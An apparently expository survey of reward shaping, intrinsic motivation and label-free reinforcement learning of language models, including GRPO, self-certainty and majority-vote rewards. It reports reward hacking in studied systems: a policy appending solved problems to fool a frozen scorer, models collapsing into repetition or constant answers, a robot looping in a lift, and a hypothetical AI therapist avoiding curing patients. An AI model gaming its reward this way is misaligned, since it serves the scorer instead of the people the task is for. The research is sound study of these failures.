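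An ordinary curiosity bonus does not have this form. A squared prediction error is never negative, so a robot that earns 0.5 for entering an unfamiliar room loses nothing when it leaves, and the bonuses around a loop accumulate. The bonus also depends on everything the predictor has learned so far, so the same move earns different amounts at different times, whereas Φ(s) is a fixed number for each state.

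### Taking the curiosity bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extended the theorem to potentials that can depend on the whole history of training. Their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation, gives the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts the total, adjusted for the discount. If the robot earns a bonus of 1 on each of the first two steps of a three-step episode and the discount factor is 0.99, the method subtracts 1/0.99² + 1/0.99 ≈ 2.03 on the last step. When all three amounts are discounted back to the start, they sum to exactly zero.

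The proof requires that the bonus at each step not depend on later actions. Bonuses based on prediction error and random network distillation meet this condition, but empowerment does not, because it measures what the agent could do next.

Giving a bonus and deducting it at the end of the episode helps because the learner's value estimates take time to reflect the deduction, and until they do, the bonus steers exploration. But if the bonus is always positive, the large deduction at the end can teach the learner to avoid places where episodes end, which often include the goal. A normalised version therefore subtracts the average bonus at every step, so that the final deduction is about zero on average.

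Forbes and colleagues then generalised the method so that each bonus could be taken back after a fixed delay instead of at the end. They proved that this family covers every potential-based bonus that preserves the best policy. In the DoorKey setting described above, where episodes stop after 640 steps, they found:

| Bonus | Training steps to converge | Average steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
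| None | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Ordinary | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Taken back at the end, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Taken back after 10 steps, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Taken back after 1 step, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The agent needed a bonus to solve the task, but the ordinary bonus made it slow. Taking the bonus back removed most of the delay, although the version that took it back at the end without normalising never solved the task. In another test, an agent had to walk along a cliff edge to a goal. Without a bonus, it found the best route in about 500 episodes. With an ordinary random-network bonus, it took around 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards, while the normalised versions learned about as fast as the agent without a bonus.

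These results did not carry over to *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that an agent never scored a point if its bonus was taken back at the end of the episode. The deduction grows exponentially with the length of the episode. At a discount of 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction of about 23,000 on the last. Taking the bonus back after one step avoids such large deductions, but those agents still scored significantly less than agents with the ordinary bonus. A third method shrank the bonus to zero by the middle of training. Its scores were good at first, but they dropped as the bonus disappeared and never recovered.

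Their replacement keeps separate estimates of external and intrinsic value, and adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would change how actions rank. If an action looks worse than the current policy on external reward alone, the method lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action worse once the bonus is included. If the action looks at least as good, the method raises the bonus where necessary. The total bonus can then depend on what the agent does, which potential-based shaping does not allow. Forbes and colleagues proved that such bonuses can preserve the best policy in any non-trivial environment. This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which concerns bonuses that must be safe without any knowledge of the environment.

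The new guarantee depends on accurate value estimates, which are poor early on, when the agent has hardly ever scored. The most successful version starts with the unmodified bonus and phases in the correction during training. It beat the ordinary bonus over 20 runs (p = 0.038), but this is modest evidence from a single game. The earlier failures are more instructive, because those methods kept the best policy unchanged, as guaranteed, but the agents never came close to learning it.

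### A different reward for a limited learner

Potential-based shaping assumes that the learner should have the same goal as its designer. Singh, Lewis and colleagues question this assumption in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They call the designer's measure of performance fitness, and define the optimal reward function as the one that leads a particular learner to the highest average fitness across the environments it may face. The learner never receives the fitness score unless the reward function includes it.

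In one experiment, an agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes in the corners. A closed box contained food, but the agent could eat it only in the step after opening the box. Fitness was the number of meals. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one rewarded other things besides eating. Hungry agents also received more reward when a box was half open than when nothing was happening.

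The advantage was clearest when the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. No agent could gain fitness during that time, but an agent with the best reward function practised finding and opening boxes, so it was ready when food appeared. It also learned to run between the two boxes, while an agent rewarded only for fitness mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Some other reward functions led agents to open boxes even more often than the best one, but those agents left too little time to eat.

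Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute the benefit to the learner's limitations. Their agent was a simulated bird looking for a worm at the ends of three corridors. After each meal, a new worm appeared in a different corridor. The bird could not see the worm from a distance or remember which corridors it had already checked. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about once every 116,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate once every 167. The best reward function gave a small weight to eating and a much larger one to actions the bird had not recently taken in the same situation. With that reward, it ate about once every 13 steps. A bird that could keep track of the corridors it had checked ate once every 9.

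In another version, the bird could see the worm but plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The extra reward helped at intermediate planning depths, but made no difference when the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm, or when it could not plan and moved at random. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's measure.

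This does not conflict with potential-based shaping, because the theorem is about the best possible policy and the bird never finds that policy. But the bird's reward is safe only because Sorg and colleagues tested it by counting the worms the bird ate. They would have rejected a reward that made the bird run in useless circles. They still used an external measure, but to choose the reward function instead of to train the policy directly.

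Choosing a reward function this way takes a lot of computation if every candidate needs a simulated lifetime. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* points out that exhaustive search does not scale. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) instead adjust the reward function while the agent runs, in whatever direction improves the designer's measure. Both methods work only if the designer can compute that measure.

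### Treating means as ends

A bonus for exploring or for opening boxes rewards a means to an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine the effects of a reward function that conflates means with ends. In their three-state example, the learner tries to maximise its average reward per step.

Suppose the office robot waits in a lobby for a lift that arrives, on average, once every 100 steps. The reward is 0 for waiting, −1 for riding the lift, and 100 for collecting all the cans on the upper floor, which returns the robot to the lobby. The robot can also stay in the lift indefinitely, with a reward of −1 per step. A complete trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

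The lift has a low reward but a high value, because it leads to the cans. Being in the lift is worth about 97 more than being in the lobby. Now suppose the designer's reward function is a mixture of 97% true reward and 3% value:

| | Lobby | Lift | Upper floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Value, compared with the lobby | 0 | 97.1 | 99.0 |
| Mixture | 0 | 1.9 | 100.0 |

The best policy under the mixture is to ride the lift forever, which has a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. The reward for the upper floor is still about 50 times the reward for the lift, but the robot can collect the 1.9 at every step by staying in the lift, while complete trips earn an average of only 1.0 per step. With these numbers, a little over 2% of value in the mixture is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has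 the same effect if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

This confusion can arise unintentionally. People often choose between two courses of action by where they lead, but a common method of learning rewards from human choices assumes that people compare only the rewards along the way. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves by where they lead, and the comparisons connect all the states, this method recovers the value function and treats it as the reward. With that reward, the robot in the lift example would again ride forever.

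According to Marklund and colleagues, the confusion is harmful in environments where states with high reward are hard to revisit and states with high value but below-average reward are easy to revisit. They cite an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2018 with a reward function learned from people. The learned function rewarded climbing a ladder, which is a step towards the key, so the agent stayed at the top of the ladder. They also give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If it earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, it could earn more by repeating that exercise than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would leave.

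The theorem about small amounts of confusion covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also expect real reward functions to mix reward and value less neatly than their definition requires. Still, the two properties help explain why the noisy television is dangerous for a curious learner, which can easily return to it and collect the same bonus each time.

A designer who knew the value function could use it safely as a potential. Entering the lift would then add about 97 to the robot's reward, staying in it would add nothing, and returning from the upper floor to the lobby would subtract about 99. Since the robot would be rewarded for progress and penalized for losing it, it would gain nothing by stopping halfway. With a reward function learned from human choices, however, the designer would first have to work out which part of it was value.

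## Rewarding a language model for confidence and agreement

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on mathematics problems using only intrinsic reward, given either for being confident in an answer or for reaching the same answer repeatedly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewarding confidence can work against the exploration that curiosity encourages.

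### Training without an answer key

Most of this work uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several rollouts for the same question, and a formula gives each one a score u_i. The algorithm then measures how far each score lies above or below the group average:

A_i = (u_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

A_i is the rollout's advantage. Training makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in that rollout more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. To limit the change, clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by a set fraction, such as 20%, in one round. A penalty with weight β also discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point.

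With an answer key, u_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a key, researchers compute u_i from the model's own probabilities or from agreement among the rollouts, and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

The algorithm subtracts the group average, so only differences between answers to the same question matter. It doesn't help if a model is confident on easy questions and hesitant on hard ones. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* that even when confidence scores match accuracy well on average, they often fail to separate right from wrong answers to a single question. They were discussing how to choose among finished answers, but group scoring also depends on telling right answers from wrong ones.

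### The formulas

Suppose a rollout has T tokens and the model's vocabulary has V tokens. Before writing token t, the model gives each token v in the vocabulary a probability p_t(v). It then writes the token y_t.

| Reward | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | −(1/TV) · Σ_t Σ_v log(V · p_t(v)) | How far the model's probabilities are, on average, from giving every token an equal chance |
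| Token-level entropy | (1/T) · Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) · log p_t(v) | Minus the average entropy, so it is highest when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability |
| Sequence probability | p_1(y_1) · p_2(y_2) · … · p_T(y_T) | The chance that the model writes exactly this text |
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer is the group's most frequent answer, otherwise 0 | Whether the rollout agrees with the others |

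Majority vote needs a short final answer that a program can extract and compare. He and colleagues note that it therefore suits mathematics better than most open-ended tasks. The confidence formulas work on any text, but small differences between them affect what the model learns. Sequence probability favours short answers, since every extra token multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained a model on the logarithm of this probability, and its answers rapidly became shorter and less accurate. When they divided the logarithm by the number of tokens, another model learned to write overly long answers. A small model rewarded for low entropy learned to repeat a single character whatever the question, presumably because repetition is easy to predict.

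Self-certainty also has no upper limit, unlike the entropy reward, which cannot exceed zero. It keeps rising as the model makes unlikely tokens even less likely. For example, if the probabilities of four possible tokens change from 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001, self-certainty rises from 2.1 to 3.8, but what the model writes hardly changes.

### Four answers scored by hand

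Suppose a model has to add 17 and 26, and can write only the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its four rollouts give 43, 43, 42 and 33. The correct answer is 43, and the last rollout left out the carried 1.

For the first digit, the model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 to the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4. Multiplying each probability by 4 and taking logarithms gives −0.92, −0.92, −0.22 and 0.88. Self-certainty at this position is the negative of their average, or 0.295. After writing a 4, the model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 to the second digit. These are the same numbers in another order, so self-certainty is again 0.295. After writing a 3, the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to another 3 and 0.01 to each other digit. Self-certainty there is 2.08, and the average over the two positions in that rollout is 1.19.

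| Rollout | Self-certainty | Advantage | Majority vote | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 (correct) | 0.30 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 43 (correct) | 0.30 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 42 (wrong) | 0.30 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| 33 (wrong) | 1.19 | +1.73 | 0 | −1 |

Training on self-certainty would make 33 more likely and both correct answers less likely. Self-certainty also gives 43 and 42 the same score, because it depends on the model's probabilities before it writes each digit, not on which digit it then writes. Majority vote rewards the correct answer here, but only because the model gives it most often. Sequence probability would rank 43 first (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), then 33 (0.19), then 42 (0.12), so two measures of confidence can disagree about the best answer. These probabilities are invented to produce a conflict. If the model were confident after carrying the 1 and uncertain after forgetting it,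 self-certainty would favour 43.

### Self-certainty as the only reward

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, is GRPO with self-certainty in place of checked answers. They trained Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. In the main experiments, each update used 128 problems with seven rollouts per problem. They also tried OLMo-2, an Allen Institute for AI model with public training data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new mathematics problems and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

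| Model | Test | Before training | Trained on checked answers | Trained on self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 9.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Programs | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Programs | 2.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Mathematics | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 |
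| OLMo-2-7B | Programs | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

In mathematics, rewarding self-certainty worked as well as rewarding checked answers, or nearly as well. The 1.5B model gained the most, but its gain is the least impressive. It started at 9% partly because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of its improvement must have come from learning to respond to the prompt at all.

The 3B model's gain in programming attracted more attention because the model had trained only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to rewarding the whole text instead of just the final answer. Their models began to explain their reasoning before writing code, which the researchers interpret as producing text that is easier for the model itself to follow. But the advantage over rewarding checked answers disappeared in the 7B model, and even in the 3B model it depended on the penalty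 for drifting. The 3B model scored 15.3% with β = 0.005 but only 8.1% with no penalty, which was lower than before training, so the reward alone was not enough to produce the transfer.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that self-certainty resists hacking as long as the current policy computes it. To test this, they had a frozen copy of the original model score the answers. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. When the current policy scored its own answers, training remained stable. They attribute this to the reward changing along with the policy, which leaves no fixed scorer to exploit.

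The experiment shows that a frozen scorer is easy to exploit, but letting the scorer change during training does not tie it to correctness. The original settings failed on the 7B model even though the current model did the scoring. That model tended to solve the problem and then start on an unrelated one, increasingly so as training went on, which closely resembles the hack. Zhao and colleagues restored stability with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and 16 rollouts per problem. In a later study by He and colleagues, accuracy eventually declined in longer training with every intrinsic reward they tested.

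### Majority vote on the test questions

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the test questions without seeing the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 rollouts, and a program takes the most frequent answer as the label. The model then trains on 32 of the rollouts, earning a reward of 1 for each that matches the label and 0 for the rest. The vote is repeated throughout training, so the labels change with the model.

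The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on the MATH-500 test and from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a much harder competition. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. But the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers to set an upper limit, and training with majority vote came close to it. Zhao and colleagues got a similar result when they trained and tested on different problems. Their 3B model scored 63.6% with majority vote, the same as with checked answers, although its programming did not improve.

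Zuo and colleagues report that a model trained on its own majority votes can become more accurate than its original votes. On every benchmark, single answers from the trained 7B model were more accurate than majority answers from the original. The researchers credit the repeated voting, since a better model produces better labels. On AIME 2024, however, the original model's votes were already right for 37% of the questions. Most of the rise to 40.2% could therefore come from the model reliably giving answers that were already its most common ones.

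Surprisingly, training helped even though the labels for AIME were wrong 63% of the time at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the wrong label either, so they correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

The 92% figure overstates how good the signal is. Suppose that 10 of 64 rollouts share a wrong answer, 4 are correct, and the other 50 are wrong in different ways. The rewards are right for those 50, or 78% of the rollouts, but all 10 rewarded answers are wrong and the 4 correct ones get nothing. After group scoring, the 10 have an advantage of +2.3 each and all the others −0.4, so training most strongly reinforces the shared wrong answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also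 argues that the majority answer may reflect a systematic error, and that voting discards anything the minority answers could have contributed.

The method therefore depends on how often the model is already right. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5B model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest problems and by 17 on the hardest. As of November 2026, no formal framework yet existed for predicting when majority-vote pseudo-labels are reliable, according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

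### Ranking answers by confidence

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, measure confidence only in the final answer, ignoring the reasoning before it. A frozen model writes ten solutions to each question, each starting from a different first token. For every token of the final answer, a program takes the probability of the likeliest token minus that of the runner-up, and then averages these gaps. If the likeliest tokens have a probability of 0.7 and the next ones 0.2, the score is 0.5. The scores rank the ten solutions, a separate reward model learns to reproduce the ranking, and the language model trains on that reward model's scores.

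Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, improved from 54.5% to 61.1% on a test of common-sense questions. A version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 53.7% to 58.6% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but fell from 79.4% to 78.1% on an easier set called MultiArith. Before training, the Qwen model could already score 58.5% on GSM8K by generating ten solutions and picking the most confident, so on that test training mainly taught it to reach in one attempt the answers it could previously find by comparing ten.

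Van Niekerk and colleagues found that rewarding confidence often improved the match between confidence and accuracy, although it might be expected to make a model overconfident. Phi-2's average mismatch fell from 25 percentage points before training to 20 afterwards. In one case the model gave the same wrong answer before and after training, but its probability for that answer fell from 0.99 to 0.71. The researchers claim better calibration on every task without any loss of accuracy, but their results do not quite support this. Accuracy fell slightly on MultiArith, and the mismatch grew slightly for Gemma 2 on both arithmetic tests.

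### The case for confidence and agreement

These rewards could work because confidence and agreement often track correctness. Zhao and colleagues found that their trained models had significantly higher self-certainty on correct answers than on wrong ones. Agreement is informative because a sum has many possible wrong answers but usually only one right answer. If a model is right 30% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time, the most common answer among 64 rollouts will almost always be right.

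No person has to label anything, so the supply of training questions is much larger. Self-certainty can also distinguish between rollouts when all seven are wrong. With checked answers, they would all score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. This might help explain why Intuitor was ahead after ten updates of the 1.5B model, with 36.8% against 29.6% for checked answers. Training the 3B model for one pass through the data with self-certainty and then one with checked answers brought it to 67.2% in mathematics, compared with 64.4% for two passes with checked answers.

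Yang and colleagues give two conditions for rewarding low entropy. Before training begins, the model must give good solutions a useful share of its probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand. When both conditions hold, the reward can make existing abilities more reliable, but higher scores alone do not show that the model has learned anything new.

### Random and wrong rewards

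If a model's scores rise after training on confidence, the information in the confidence signal may not be the cause. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested whether scores can rise without an informative signal by training models on rewards with little or no information about correctness. Every run used GRPO and the same training problems, and only the reward differed. The table shows the results on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% before this training.

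| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Checked answers | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The original model's most frequent answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

On this model, majority-vote rewards appear to work almost as well as rewards based on an answer key, but so do random rewards. This was not true of OLMo2 and Llama 3 models, where random, wrong-answer and format rewards mostly made no difference or lowered the scores. OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with rewards based on checked answers.

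Shao and colleagues also tried Zuo and colleagues' method on ten models. It worked well on Qwen models but often produced no gain on others, whereas Zuo and colleagues had reported improvements for Llama and Mistral models. Differences in set-up may explain some of the discrepancy. Before either study trained it, the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model scored 48.6% on MATH-500 in one study and 36.8% in the other.

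Qwen2.5-Math had a useful habit that the other models lacked. In 65% of its answers, the 7B model wrote a Python program as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the program and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 61% of the answers with code and in only about a third of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 96%, and accuracy rose with it. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without training, while the same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When training rewarded correct answers, the use of code also rose at first but then declined as the model got better at reasoning in words, so rewarding correctness did more than strengthen the habit.

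Shao and colleagues attribute the way random rewards strengthen behaviour a model already has to clipping, which limits how far an update is encouraged to move a token's probability. The advantages random rewards produce average out to zero, so on their own they should not push the model in a consistent direction. With a clipping limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 gets no further encouragement beyond 0.12. For a token at 0.9 the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never restricts its increase. This asymmetry favours tokens that were already likely. When the researchers removed clipping, the consistent improvement disappeared, and separate runs got better or worse by chance.

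*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes two rival explanations. One is that Qwen2.5-Math's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the 7B model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other is that stronger models benefit in general, based on findings that clipping has too little effect to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination explanation and concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

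*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the effect to find out what models can already do, by training them on random rewards. How much a model gains depends on its starting state and on the prompt. But when Zhao and colleagues tried random rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, its performance deteriorated severely. A random reward is therefore a useful control only if researchers run it on the same model, with the same prompts and settings, as the reward they want to test.

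Experiments also need to control for the effect of the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, from the group behind the coin-toss experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning is supposed to improve reasoning, it should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

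These findings weaken the evidence from Qwen models most. In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues state that random rewards can produce large gains on these models, and that such gains need not reflect any real improvement in ability. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after all the models' training data, rewards based on checked answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Intuitor's seven-point gain in mathematics on OLMo-2 is better evidence for confidence rewards, because Shao and colleagues found that uninformative rewards did little for the same model. Self-certainty probably carried some information about correctness there, though the two groups used different set-ups and nobody tested the coin-toss reward alongside self-certainty.

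## Why confidence rewards rise and then collapse

The gains from rewarding confidence and agreement do not last. He et al. tested five of these rewards, and in nearly every setting accuracy rose at first, sometimes as fast as when training used an answer key, then fell while the reward kept rising. They attribute this to sharpening, in which training makes the model more certain of the answers it already favoured. Sharpening explains much of the initial rise in accuracy but does not fully explain the later fall.

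### How the majority answer takes over

The theory starts from a standard training objective, the average reward minus β times the penalty for drifting. If the reward r stays fixed, the policy that maximises this objective gives each rollout y its old probability times e^(r(y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

With majority vote, the multiplier is e^(1/β) for rollouts that end in the majority answer and 1 for all others. Let p be the probability that a rollout ends in the majority answer, and p′ the same probability after the update. The rescaling cancels out of the odds, which leaves

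p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p).

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant. Suppose β = 1, so the constant is e (about 2.72), and 40% of a model's rollouts for 17 + 26 end in 43.

| Round | Odds of the majority answer | Its share of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 4.93 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 13.39 | 0.93 |

The table would be the same if the majority answer had been 33, because the formula does not depend on which answer is right. Rollouts that reach the same answer also keep their relative probabilities, so the reward does not favour sound reasoning over a lucky guess.

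He et al. prove that the share of the majority answer approaches 1 and that the remaining share eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. The proof assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the best policy. A real update covers only part of that distance. If it covers a tenth, the share in the example rises from 0.40 to 0.424 in the first round, instead of to 0.64 with a full update.

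To check the assumptions, they trained a model on four problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per update. The most frequent answer's share started between 7% and 15% and rose to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 updates. On one problem, the share took ten updates to grow from 12.7% to 39.4%, and ten more to reach 91.1%. The most frequent answer never changed.

The theorem is a better guide to the direction of training than to its speed. He and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a penalty for drifting, so β was zero and the multiplier had no finite value. When they did add a penalty, they set β to 0.005, which makes the multiplier e²⁰⁰. According to the theorem, training would then essentially converge in a single complete round.

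The proof also covers only majority vote. For sequence probability and similar rewards, He and colleagues sketch a related argument, in which a more likely rollout earns more reward, so training makes it even more likely and raises its reward further. Self-certainty does not fit this argument, as they acknowledge, because a more likely rollout does not always have higher self-certainty. In the earlier worked example, the wrong answer 33 earned more reward than 43, although the model wrote 43 more often.

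### The rise and the fall

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They based one copy's rewards on majority vote and the other's on the answer key, then tested both on three sets of competition problems. At first the majority-vote copy did as well as the other or better. Later its reward kept rising while its test scores fell.

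Better settings delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. With 32 rollouts per question, the model collapsed within 180 steps, while with eight it remained stable for a full pass through the data. More rollouts make the vote more reliable, but they also push the model harder towards the winning answer. Splitting each batch of 64 questions into 64 separate updates caused a collapse within 20 steps, since most of those updates relied on votes from an earlier version of the model. A penalty for drifting delayed the collapse by about 40 steps. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

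Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found collapses in separate experiments with 1,024 training problems. Majority vote helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, whereas He and colleagues found it one of the steadiest rewards. Training length may explain part of the difference, because He and colleagues compared the five rewards over only one pass through the data.

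He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding the average log-probability of its words. On 22 of them, the model kept its initial answer and became more certain of it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct. When it was, training could move the model towards the right answer even if it had initially favoured a different one.

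### What sharpening leaves unexplained

Sharpening on its own should not make a model worse at questions it can already answer. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 40, its majority answer is right and has a probability of 0.5. On the other 60, the majority answer is wrong and the right one has a probability of 0.1. Its accuracy is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%. Sharpening raises accuracy to 40% by the time every majority answer has a probability of 1, and accuracy then stays there.

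The measurements rule out this simple explanation. He and colleagues track reward accuracy, the share of rollouts for which majority vote gives the same reward as the answer key. In the example, complete sharpening would leave reward accuracy at 40%, because every rollout would earn a 1, which is correct only on the 40 good questions. In several of their runs, reward accuracy fell below 1%. That can happen only if the model's rollouts agree on wrong answers to almost every question, including those on which its majority answer used to be right. The theorem's first assumption must therefore have failed during the collapse.

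Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote. The model improved for a while but collapsed after 500 steps, as the policy converged on a single output. A model that answers 0 to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward whatever the question.

Another of their experiments suggests that wrong labels alone do not cause a collapse. They replaced some of the answers in the answer key with the model's most frequent wrong answer, then trained the model on it. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains even when 70% of the answers were wrong, although Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong. These labels stayed fixed, and at least 30% of them were right. With majority vote, the labels depend on the model's answers, so a model can earn more reward by changing the labels instead of matching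 them.

### Short answers and endless repetition

Confidence rewards also fail in ways that depend on how the formula treats length. If the reward is the probability of the whole sequence, an answer of 5 words at 0.9 each scores 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, while an answer of 50 words at 0.95 each scores 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08. The short answer gets the higher reward, even though the model was less certain of each word in it. In the experiments by He and colleagues, a model trained on this reward gave shorter and shorter answers until they were too brief to be useful.

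Averaging over the words reverses the order, since 0.95 is higher than 0.9. But a model can raise its average by adding words that are easy to predict, and repeats of what it has just written are among the easiest. If the 50-word answer continues with 200 repeated words at 0.99 each, its average (a geometric mean) rises from 0.95 to 0.98. He and colleagues tested two averaged rewards, one based on entropy and the other on log-probability, and both led the model to pad its answers with repetition.

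They suggest that dividing by length would probably remove the bias towards short answers. But the average log-probability is already divided by length, and it produced repetition instead. Majority vote avoids both problems because it depends only on the final answer, so padding the reasoning doesn't increase the reward. Self-certainty also declined slowly in these runs, although it too led to padding in the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues.

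### Stock phrases in writing

Open-ended writing has no final answer to vote on, so confidence is the more natural reward. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on good writing and froze a copy. They then trained the model further, rewarding it for the average log-probability that the frozen copy gave to the model's words.

This reward favours the most probable word. Suppose a sentence begins "The moon was", and the frozen copy gives "bright" a probability of 0.5, "pale" 0.3 and "bruised" 0.2. A policy that follows these probabilities receives an average reward of −1.03, while one that always writes "bright" receives −0.69. No policy can do better, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. The same pressure on every word leads to predictable text with little variety, a tendency that Wang and colleagues call triviality bias.

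Their correction compares the frozen copy with the same model before fine-tuning. If s is the probability of a word after fine-tuning and b its probability before, the reward for the word is

log s + k · (1 − s)^λ · log(s/b).

The added term is positive for words that fine-tuning made more likely, and the factor (1 − s)^λ switches it off for words that are nearly certain anyway. Wang and colleagues used k = 3 and λ = 2. With invented probabilities for the moon example, the rewards are:

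| Next word | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Confidence reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bright | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| pale | 0.45 | 0.30 | −1.20 | −1.80 |
| bruised | 0.05 | 0.20 | −1.61 | +1.05 |

A rare word earns nothing extra for being rare. "Bruised" wins because the model learned from good writing to use it more often.

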